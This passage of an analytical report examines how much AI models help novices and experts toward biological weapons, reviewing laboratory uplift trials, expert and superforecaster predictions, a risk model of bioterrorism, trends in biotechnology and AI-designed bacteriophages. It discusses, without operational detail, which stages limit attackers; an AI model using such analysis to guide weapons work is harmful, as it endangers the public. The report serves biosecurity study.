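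Its observations are more useful than its totals. An earlier version of the set-up used a model that could speak and see, and volunteers found it distracting. It also gave them confident instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. OpenAI's o1, the text model that replaced it, seemed to avoid this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think such studies will usually be too small for formal statistics, and that researchers should instead record exactly where people succeed and fail. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that any help shows up clearly. The risk, as the Active Site trial shows, is that a task can be so hard that almost nobody finishes it with AI either. They also recommend dividing the work into stages and measuring each one, which is a reasonable answer to both problems.

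Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic tested novices with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 on planning how to acquire a biological weapon and found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants. Anthropic's tests also covered planning but not the laboratory work, where most of the Active Site novices failed.

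Anthropic's more recent work with experts has the same limit, because the teams who used Claude Mythos 5.2 on research scenarios produced written reports rather than laboratory results. Nobody has published a controlled laboratory trial that measures how much AI helps trained biologists.

The gap is serious because the novice results may not apply to experts. Faulty advice that makes a novice's experiment fail might delay an expert by only an afternoon. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why trained researchers have reported good results from working with AI while their own participants did not.

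METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, and new research has no agreed definition of success. Work closer to real danger also needs stricter oversight. METR recommends piloting such trials now.

### How much protection does tacit knowledge give?

The argument over tacit knowledge is older than these trials. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues reviewed the available research, found much of it speculative or weak in method, and concluded that the AI systems of the time did not pose an immediate risk. That was a fair summary of the research, which included no large laboratory trials, but the models it covered are long out of date.

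In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues dispute the idea that inexperience keeps people safe. They argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure correctly and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions, or to diagnose a kind of failure that nobody has documented, can take years. In their view, only this last group of skills, which they call expert judgement, is a real barrier, and the simplest routes to harm do not require it.

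They argue that basic skills are within reach because American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students enter an international biology competition each year. This evidence is weaker than it looks because degree students have teachers, and the dispute is about whether someone without a teacher can learn laboratory work.

The Active Site trial is better evidence about that person, and its results partly support each side. More than half of the internet group mastered cell culture in eight weeks with no instruction and no AI. The team had expected that task to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, so this result favours Jia and colleagues. But only about one person in 17 completed all three core tasks, with or without AI, even though somebody else had equipped the laboratory. Eight weeks was evidently too short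 for most people, and the trial can't show what they would have managed in a year.

Some of the disagreement comes from how people use the word "tacit". Jia and colleagues describe an existing distinction between three kinds of tacit knowledge: expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, skill that exists as muscle memory, and knowledge that belongs to groups who work together. AI is well suited to supplying the first, but a text conversation is a poor way to teach the second, which may be why the Active Site participants preferred YouTube. The errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found were mistakes about information available on a screen rather than tacit knowledge, so counting them as failures of tacit knowledge made the barrier look higher than it was.

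The hardest part of the dispute to settle is whether the simplest routes to harm need only basic skills. Researchers can't argue this fully in public without publishing details of those routes, so outsiders have to rely partly on the judgement of people with relevant experience, and those people disagree.

### Trials take longer than models last

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and required more than a year of dedicated work from a team of four. METR considers the money a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who can organise such a study. LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark, cost more, at $2.9 million.

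It is hard to speed up a trial by spending more money. Four frontier models came out while this one was running. Participants received two new models from the three companies, GPT-5 after about six weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, so the AI they were using changed during the trial. The researchers published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the reanalysis that changed their meaning appeared nearly nine months after that.

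A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial like this takes too long to inform the decision to release the model it tests. METR's essay, which gives the personal view of one of the trial's authors, proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from the release schedule. Companies would keep testing each new model with benchmarks, and the trials would show whether benchmark scores still predicted what people can do in a laboratory. Since most of a trial's costs are fixed, each one could cover several models.

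The plan works only if companies can tighten safeguards after release when a trial has worrying results. METR accepts that the plan does not apply to releases that nobody can reverse, so it does not cover open-weight models.

The Active Site trial gives only one point at which both test scores and laboratory performance are known. Forecasting a trend needs at least two, so a second trial with the same tasks would be useful beyond its own result. In the meantime, Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison suggests a cheaper test, giving each new model the problems on which older ones misled novices. This would measure the quality of a model's advice within days of its release, but not whether people could act on it.

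### Real users

Even a perfect trial would not measure how many people want to cause harm. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of possible biological weapons work, which suggest that some people bring such work to general-purpose models outside any experiment.

These cases are poor evidence of uplift. Anthropic stopped the users, so nobody knows what they would have achieved, and no comparison group shows how far they would have got with the internet alone. Some may have been legitimate researchers, or people with no realistic chance of doing anything.

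The five cases can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse either. A company sees only its own customers, not people who use open-weight models, and it discloses only cases that its monitoring detects. If Anthropic's next report contained ten cases, the increase could reflect more misuse, more customers or better detection.

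## How well have experts predicted AI's biological abilities?

Estimates of the risk come mostly from asking people, because nobody can run a trial of real attacks and the cases that companies intercept don't give a rate. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, has run two surveys on AI and biology, both with some questions whose answers became known within months. Most participants expected AI to need more than five years to reach a test result that it reached almost at once, and they expected it to help novices in a laboratory far more than it did.

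### Linking a test result to a risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* appeared in July 2025 and was the largest study of expert opinion on the subject up to then. Its 68 participants were 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one or the other. The superforecasters were chosen for their record in predicting geopolitical events.

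Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people or do more than $1 trillion of damage. They then estimated it again under 13 different assumptions about what AI would be able to do by early 2026. Each of these later estimates is a conditional forecast, written P(B | A), which gives the probability of the distant event people care about (B) if something that can be tested soon (A) happens. If A happens, there is already an estimate of B on record that participants made before they knew A would happen.

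The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If every such epidemic killed at least 100,000 people, these risks would mean at least 300 and 1,500 expected deaths a year, though an epidemic could also count because of economic damage alone. Some other assumptions raised the experts' median by a similar amount. The virology assumption raised the superforecasters' estimate less, from 0.38% to 0.7%. Both groups gave their highest estimates, 2.3% for the experts and 3% for the superforecasters, for a combined case in which AI helped novices with laboratory work, planning and obtaining materials.

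A person's overall estimate has to agree with their conditional ones:

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)

Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, can consistently give AI at most a 20% chance of matching them in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians don't have to obey this rule exactly, but the low starting figure evidently depended on a belief that AI would probably not match the virologists by early 2026.

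The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% isn't an estimate of what the test result would cause. If AI matches top virologists by early 2026, it has probably improved quickly in many other ways too, and participants may have included the effects of those improvements in their forecasts.

The institute also asked how much safeguards would help. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus in a laboratory. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models had to stay closed and resist attempts to trick them, and major economies required DNA synthesis companies to check their orders and customers. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk.

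That estimate is encouraging, but it assumes the whole package, including closed models, and open-weight models were already just months behind closed ones when UK AISI measured the gap in December 2025. Checks on DNA orders would also stop some attempts that don't involve AI, which may account for part of the fall. Nobody has been able to test how well these experts judge safeguards.

### A result expected after 2030

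The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Most participants thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030, and experts' predicted dates for most of the 13 capabilities fell between 2030 and 2040. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team. AI had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

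The participants had some excuse. SecureBio did not publish the virology test until April, so the participants had no AI scores to extrapolate from. TIME also reports that they didn't know SecureBio was already giving the test to AI systems.

Missing data can't be the whole explanation, though, because forecasters have made the same mistake on well-known tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. Scores on three established AI benchmarks rose much further than most participants expected. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. On average, experts had given the four outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%.

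Once o3 had matched the virologists, the survey's answers seemed to imply that the annual risk was now 1.5%, and TIME reported that AI could make human-caused pandemics five times more likely. But forecasters don't seem to have raised their estimates to match. Later in 2025 the institute asked 77 people about a very similar outbreak in 2028, and their median was 0.3% again. This was a different panel, so the comparison is loose, but a fivefold increase should still have been visible. Some of the 77 may not have known about the virology result. Others may have decided that the test meant less than people had thought, because AI had passed it and nothing terrible had followed.

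Conditional forecasts in general have this weakness. People answer while picturing a particular kind of world, and the world may look quite different when the condition comes true. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the original participants the same questions again, which would be a much better check than comparing two panels.

### Predictions of the laboratory trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks either with AI or with only the internet. The forecasters estimated how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

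| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All the groups' forecasts were too high, and the virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, overestimated the most. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work was when they started, or were thinking of their students, who can ask someone for help. The trial's designers had also been too optimistic, planning for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

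The ranking is uncertain, because none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the gap between the virologists and everyone else in their forecasts of the AI group's success. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6.5% of the time. The researchers also redrew their sample at random many times and found the same order of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in more than 75% of the draws. They call the ordering robust, which seems generous when up to a quarter of the draws could have produced a different order.

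The ranking also depends on how accuracy is measured. Going by median forecasts, the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, while the virologists expected it to rise by only a third. The virologists badly overestimated how well novices would do, but their forecast of how much AI would multiply novices' chances was, if anything, closer to the result. The superforecasters' error about AI's effect was not large in absolute terms either. They expected AI to raise the success rate by about eight percentage points, just above the 6.9-point upper end of the trial's 95% interval.

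Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and asked again about a large outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters reduced their estimates of what novices could do by more than their estimates of the risk. That makes sense if they thought much of the risk came from sources other than novices, and the question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

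Answers were also closer together in the second round. Parry and colleagues describe this as growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the trial's results, and people who see the same numbers can converge without becoming more accurate.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a future trial would have to show to change their minds. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The forecasters therefore considered the trial informative, but a fivefold advantage in the laboratory only about doubled their estimate of the risk.

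They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030, with half of the 2030 answers between 8% and 15%. In a group of 77 novices, 7% is about five people and 11% is about eight, compared with the four who succeeded in 2025. A second trial of the same size could hardly distinguish either figure from the original result.

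These forecasts look too cautious. The forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues showed that bad advice from the models had ruined many of the novices' attempts at one of the core tasks, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Parry and colleagues themselves wonder whether progress will again be faster than forecast, as it was with test scores. The 2026 forecast can't be scored until somebody publishes a repeat of the study.

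### Two errors in opposite directions

Similar groups of people predicted that AI would reach high test scores much later than it did, and greatly overestimated how much practical help it would give, possibly because they expected the two to go together. Someone who believes that an AI able to solve virologists' problems will also make a beginner competent will tend to think such an AI is far off, and to expect a lot of practical help from any AI that is already close to it. AI reached the test result early, but the practical help did not come with it, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

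If that is right, the 1.5% estimate was probably too high as a response to the virology result alone. But the errors don't cancel out, because they concern different quantities. Being five years late on one is no reason to think that an estimate of the other, or of the risk, is about right on average.

Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament but better on the Active Site trial. A general habit of expecting little to change would produce both results, because it leads to large errors when scores are climbing and small ones when an experiment finds no effect. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament beat neither a simple rule that assumed no change nor one that extended the current trend. Someone who knew nothing about biology could also have beaten the superforecasters on the Active Site trial by assuming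 that AI would make no difference.

In the same tournament, participants who underestimated AI's test scores overestimated how quickly green technology would advance. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. People may generally underestimate how fast software will progress and overestimate how fast things that somebody has to build or do by hand will. A few examples can't establish that, but it would fit what happened in biology.

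All this evidence is limited. The virology result and the trial are each a single event, and the trial had wide margins of error. Combining forecasts is still worthwhile, because in the 2022 tournament the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's.

### Why the risk figures can't be checked

Suppose one person puts the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic has a 99.7% chance on the lower estimate and a 98.5% chance on the higher one, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.012. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would need more than 240 such years to become 95% confident in the lower one, and the risk would have changed many times by then. A single epidemic would not settle the question either, since it would favour the higher estimate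 by only five to one.

History doesn't help much either, because it contains so few events of this kind that very different estimates fit it about equally well.

So far, accuracy on ordinary questions hasn't helped identify whose forecasts of rare events to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on catastrophic risks. The 15 forecasters who were most accurate on the Active Site trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, somewhat below the whole group's 0.3%. The middle half of those 15 estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. Among all 77 forecasters, the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Some of these people think the danger is negligible and others think it is one of the largest in the world, a disagreement that the median of 0.3% doesn't show.

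Other panels' figures are hard to compare with these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm within five years. That is far higher than 0.3% a year, but it includes cases where AI gains a dangerous capability and nobody dies from it.

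AI models can now make forecasts as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard on which four leading models estimate the chances of various disasters, including human-caused epidemics. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. A panel of human experts who answered a similar question gave a median of 2%. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, so AI forecasts deserve to be taken seriously on questions whose answers become known. But catastrophe forecasts, whether from AI or people, can't be checked against a series of past outcomes, so we can't tell whether 6% is a better estimate than 2%.

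### Building an estimate from its parts

A researcher can break the risk into factors, estimate each from whatever evidence exists, and multiply them, rather than ask for one number. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, does this for epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are deliberately started by a lone individual or a group of up to five. It leaves out states and larger organisations, so its estimate is closer to a minimum than a total.

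Expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Factor | Meaning | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | People with the relevant education and enough money | High |
| L | Share who could succeed at the laboratory work | Low |
| O | Share who could also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | Medium |
| R | Share who would try in a given year | Low |
| E | Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Low |
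| D | Deaths if it does | High |

Historical data are good for estimating some factors but almost useless for others. Education and income statistics give A. Natural pandemics are a guide to D, although no deliberate release has ever caused a pandemic. For the remaining factors, Righetti combines past cases, interviews, and answers from the same 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who took part in the institute's first survey.

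The chance of success depends on how long an attacker will keep trying, and few biological cases exist from which to learn this. Righetti therefore compares the survey's estimates with how long terrorists spent preparing bombings and other attacks, and checks the pattern against ordinary behaviour, such as how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. The sources give roughly similar results, with about half of people giving up each time the required effort doubles. The survey's participants thought biological attackers would give up somewhat sooner. If most attackers would stop within months, AI that helps only the very persistent would add little to the total risk.

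Righetti then asks what would change if AI crossed two thresholds. The first is crossed if a controlled trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus by ten percentage points. The second is crossed if expert judges find that AI helps people produce satisfactory plans for an attack. The number of people worldwide who could do such work would rise elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The increase in risk is smaller because Righetti assumes that most of the newly capable people belong to groups less likely to attempt an attack than trained biologists are.

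Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the difference at roughly $100 billion, enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's safety framework. These are middle values from simulations that draw each factor from a range, so multiplying the typical value of each factor doesn't reproduce them exactly.

Righetti's 90% intervals for the annual chance are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI advance and 0.15% to 13% with it. Much of the uncertainty concerns factors that are the same in both cases, such as how likely a release is to spread, and it moves both estimates up or down together. The relative increase is therefore less uncertain than either estimate, provided the two thresholds would have the effects that Righetti assumes. For the same reason, the overlap between the intervals doesn't mean that AI might make no difference in the model.

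Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median rise was from 0.1% to 0.6%, somewhat lower than Righetti's. This is modest support, because they had seen Righetti's figures and may have stayed close to them. The rough agreement with the institute's 0.3% and 1.5% isn't independent confirmation either, because some of the model's inputs came from the survey and the two studies define the event differently.

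The model's main value is that it shows people where they disagree. Someone who rejects the total can identify the input they dispute, such as R, and change it in Righetti's online version. The model also lets people use trial results in risk estimates. In the Active Site trial, the upper end of the interval for AI's effect was 6.9 percentage points, below the ten that Righetti's laboratory threshold requires. The comparison is rough because the tasks, participants and time allowed were different, but it suggests that the models of mid-2025 had not reached that threshold.

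### A public forecast with dates

Few past forecasts give dates for when AI would gain particular biological abilities. In the second half of 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, one contributor to a public internet forum gave a median date for when general-purpose models would provide each of four levels of help.

| Who gets help, and with what | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
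| Experts, with known weapons | Already reached | No published controlled laboratory trial with experts |
| Novices, with known weapons | Late 2025 | Companies could not rule it out; the Active Site trial found no significant advantage |
| Experts, with new weapons | Late 2026 | Anthropic's newest model had not crossed the company's threshold |
| Novices, with new weapons | Early 2028 | Not yet due |

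The late-2025 forecast for novices was about right or even a little late by the precautionary standard that OpenAI and Anthropic used, but no controlled laboratory trial has shown that AI reached that level in 2025. *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a commentary on the debate, recounts that OpenAI had concluded by April 2025 that its models were approaching its high-risk level, and that Anthropic reported in May that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance on planning tasks 2.53-fold. Anthropic then applied stricter safeguards.

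The late-2026 forecast looks slightly too early so far, but a median forecast should be too early about half the time. The forecaster extended a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, while conceding that software is a very weak guide to biology. Expert teams working with Claude Mythos 5.2 wrote reports that scored low on feasibility, which suggests that at least one part of the problem has not followed the software trend.

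The forecaster gave dates and listed signs to look for, which is more than most people in this field have done. But the signs included statements by AI companies and reports from biologists that they routinely use AI, and neither measures how much anyone's abilities improved. If the forecaster had named a trial and a required result for each level, we would now know whether the late-2025 forecast was right, or at least everyone would agree that the trial had not taken place.

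## Why is it harder to forecast two fast-moving fields than one?

Most of the forecasts described so far are about AI. But what people can do in biology with AI's help also depends on biotechnology: what it costs to read and make DNA, how much laboratory work machines can do, and what data exist for training new tools. Both fields are changing quickly, and each affects how fast the other advances.

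### Why the hardest stage matters most

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple mathematical model of biological risk as a chain of N steps. The chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

Suppose someone must get through four stages, with chances of 90%, 80%, 50% and 1%. These numbers are illustrative and don't represent any real activity. The chance of getting through all four is 0.36%. The table shows how that chance changes if AI makes the three easier stages certain, if something else raises the hardest stage to 10%, or if both happen.

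| | Easier stages unchanged | Easier stages certain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest stage at 1% | 0.36% | 1% |
| Hardest stage at 10% | 3.6% | 10% |

Even perfect help with three of the four stages leaves the overall chance of success at 1%, because the hardest stage still succeeds only one time in a hundred. A stage that already succeeds nine times in ten has little room to improve. This explains why, as Sandberg and Nelson found, the hardest step is the main limit on what people can do when steps differ in difficulty.

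AI's help with the easier stages still matters because it increases the effect of any later advance. Raising the hardest stage's chance of success from 1% to 10% adds about three percentage points to the overall chance if the other stages are unchanged, and nine if AI has already made them certain. AI could therefore improve for years with little visible effect on risk, and an advance in laboratory equipment could then have three times the effect it would have had before. The bottleneck can also move. If the hardest stage in the example rose to 90%, the stage at 50% would become the bottleneck, and forecasters might not have been watching it.

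Sandberg and Nelson also asked whether the danger comes mainly from a few powerful actors or from many weak ones. They assumed that an actor's chance of succeeding at each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, and that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. When causing harm takes many steps, a powerful actor is the most likely source, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become more likely.

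Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that a weak actor has a 30% chance of completing each step while a strong one has a 90% chance. With ten steps, the strong actor has about 0.35 expected successes, roughly six times the weak actors' combined 0.06. With five steps, the weak actors together have about 24 expected successes and the strong one has 0.6. Technology that merges several steps into one could therefore change who is most dangerous, even if no single step became easier.

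Sandberg and Nelson assumed the shapes of the model's curves, so it is a way of reasoning rather than a measurement. It also treats the steps as independent for an actor of a given power. But people have uneven skills, and the Active Site trial showed that failing at one task can prevent someone from starting the next.

### Which trends are smooth?

A forecaster who knew which stage was hardest would still need to predict when it would get easier. Such predictions can be badly wrong, as the cost of reading DNA shows. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost for large laboratories to read a human-sized genome fell fairly steadily from about $95 million in 2001 to about $7 million in late 2007. Then a new generation of machines arrived, and by early 2010 the cost was under $50,000. A forecaster extending the earlier trend would have expected between $2 million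 and $3 million.

Someone who extended the new trend would have been wrong in the other direction. If prices had kept falling at their 2007 to 2010 pace, sequencing a genome would have cost about $300 by spring 2012. It actually cost about $6,000, and it stayed above $3,900 for another three years before falling again, to about $500 in 2022.

The price of making DNA has levelled off. Suppliers charged several dollars for each letter of a made-to-order gene in the early 2000s and roughly ten cents by the late 2010s, and prices have fallen much more slowly since. A forecaster can't use the trend in making DNA to predict the trend in reading it, or vice versa, even though the two sound like halves of one technology.

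The number of experiments that automated laboratories can run has grown much faster than the range of experiments they can run. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes autonomous laboratories, including remotely operated "cloud laboratories", that run experiments with little or no human involvement. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, reports that some facilities can make and test hundreds of thousands of AI-generated molecules a week. In one collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed and carried out 36,000 experiments, using the results of each round to plan the next.

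These numbers are impressive, but they come from repeating one kind of work. In a second scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (spring 2026), Teran reports that experts still considered cloud laboratories "monomodular", meaning they automate particular workflows but can't switch between tasks as a human researcher does. Most laboratories have no such robots, and even advanced ones usually need a person to help. In the chain model, the range of steps a machine can perform matters more than how many times it can perform one, because repeating one step doesn't make the others easier.

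Biological AI tools have improved more evenly. RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool that the University of Washington released in December 2025, runs about ten times as fast as its predecessor and does the work of several older models. Experts told Teran that tools were being refined in this period rather than fundamentally changed. Developers also copy new tools quickly. Boltz-1, a free competitor to Google DeepMind's protein tool AlphaFold 3, came out six months after AlphaFold 3. It has comparable abilities and used a quarter of the compute in training.

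Progress has been much slower on problems unlike those in the training data. In both scans, Teran found that large models trained on DNA from across biology generally did worse at specific tasks than small, purpose-built tools, though more training might close the gap. Average performance may be improving smoothly while performance on unfamiliar biology, which matters more for some of the worst risks, barely improves.

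Access to the tools is a separate trend. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools and rated 13 as having high potential for misuse. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download them. A tool's rating could later become too low even if the tool itself didn't change, because new software could make it easier to use.

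### How each field changes the other

AI speeds up biology mostly by reducing the number of experiments that fail. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an expert assessment for the US government, describes research as a repeated cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. The committee found that AI tools help most with ideas and design, and also help researchers learn from results. Building and testing still happen in a laboratory, but a better design needs fewer attempts.

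Biology in turn supplies the data that AI learns from. AlphaFold was trained on about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over decades and shared in a standard format. The National Academies' committee therefore considers a large, clean dataset a sign that a new AI ability may follow. Most biological data don't meet that standard. DNA sequences are plentiful, but reliable measurements of what each sequence does in a living thing are scarce, and laboratories record them in incompatible ways.

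Experts disagree about how much this matters. One told Teran that "we have all the data points we need" and lack only something smart enough to connect them. Others considered the data too messy and incomplete for AI to make large leaps. If data are the limit, progress depends on the pace of laboratory work, and outsiders may see it coming. But if better AI could make do with existing data, a single new model could bring a sudden jump.

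Outsiders may also no longer be able to see the data behind new systems. Teran reports that the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs attributed large gains in its newest system to private data and methods, and that the makers of Boltz will train models on data from the drug company Pfizer. Some companies don't let anyone outside use their latest tools. This could make misuse harder, but public results may then lag behind what the best tools can do.

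General-purpose models also connect the two fields because they can run specialist tools for people who can't program. Teran found that by spring 2026, coding agents like Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had made these tools more accessible than the dedicated scientific agents of mid-2025 had. Improvements in models' programming ability can therefore increase what people can do in biology, though no biology benchmark measures that ability.

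Because of these connections, the combined forecast can't be found by multiplying two separate ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will advance quickly over the next three years and a 50% chance that laboratory automation will, and that some dangerous ability requires both. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of both, which is correct only if the two are independent. If fast progress in AI raised the chance of fast automation to 80%, the chance of both would rise to 40%, as would the chance of neither. Linked errors make both extremes more likely and the middle less likely, so a forecaster who ignores the link will be overconfident.

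The average changes too:

E(XY) = E(X) × E(Y) + Cov(X, Y)

Here X and Y are the progress in each field, E is the average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when X and Y tend to be high or low together. If each field either stays as it is or becomes four times as productive, the average combined gain is 6.25-fold when the fields are independent and 7.6-fold when they are linked as above.

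The link could also be negative. If alarming progress in AI leads companies to restrict access, the ability to use models could spread more slowly as the models improve. Some of Teran's experts had noticed a pause in connecting general-purpose models to outside biological tools, and thought caution at Anthropic and OpenAI might explain it. The size of the link is difficult to estimate from experience because the two fields have only one shared history, and most of it is recent.

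### AI-designed bacteriophages

In March 2025 the National Academies' committee found that AI tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, though any harm would probably be local. It found that the tools might also help predict particular features of existing pathogens, but that there was too little data to do this well. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do so.

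Six months later, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect only bacteria. Genome language models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. The team used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete phage genomes.

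The models produced about 700,000 candidates, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (2026). The researchers chose about 300 and managed to make and test 285, of which 16 worked. Some of the 16 attacked their target bacteria more effectively than the natural phage used as the template. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that indexes research, reports that a mixture of the new phages cleared bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural one, while a comparable mixture of natural phages could not. This matters for medicine because doctors may be able to use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

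*Science* published the study in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues). The New York Times (2026) reported that scientists had used AI to create new kinds of viruses for the first time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai, a specialist in synthetic genomes at the University of Manchester, called the study "an important milestone" and thought its significance went far beyond phages.

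Whether the result contradicted the National Academies depends on what "from scratch" means. In a later chapter, the National Academies define *de novo* design as working without any existing example, and distinguish it from design based on a single reference. King and colleagues had a template, so the narrow claim still held. The committee had also concluded that tools could not design transmissible agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential", and designing a virus that infects bacteria doesn't test that conclusion. But the same chapter reports that AI had so far overcome only the hurdles to designing molecules. A working genome is more than a molecule with one function, so that part of the assessment was out of date within six months.

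In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (3 December 2026), eukaryote, a blogger with an academic background in phages, argues that the achievement was smaller than it sounded because the researchers had given the model extra training on close relatives of the template. The blogger compares this to training a language model on thousands of poems, including many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then giving it the opening line and asking for a poem about a man who kills an albatross. In eukaryote's view, the resulting model would know that poem rather than be able to write poetry.

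The similarity had already misled at least one reader. An internet forum user, who wrote *guess i was wrong about aixbio risks*, became more worried after reading the 2025 paper, but withdrew the argument after noticing that all the designs were more than 90% similar to existing phages. Yet Plenty of Room's *Is the age of generative biology here?* notes that many would count as new species by some standards. Biologists commonly treat phages as separate species if their genomes are less than 95% identical, so a design that is 93% identical to a known phage would count as a new species despite being a close copy.

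The evidence suggests that the result falls somewhere between a milestone and a memorised poem. Designs closer to the natural phage were more likely to work, which fits eukaryote's explanation. But King and colleagues confirmed by microscopy that one of the new phages had a working protein only distantly related to the template's, which is hard to explain as simple copying. The models seem to have learned how to vary a known design without breaking it, at least sometimes, but the study doesn't show that they could work without one.

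eukaryote does not find this reassuring. The post's summary is that AI hasn't made novel viruses yet and that researchers should "stop while we're ahead". Scientific American quotes Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who works on biosecurity and who urges great caution about extending the work to viruses of more complex life. It also notes that Evo is open-source, and that people had already adapted it to other tasks by the time *Science* published the paper, almost a year after the researchers first posted it.

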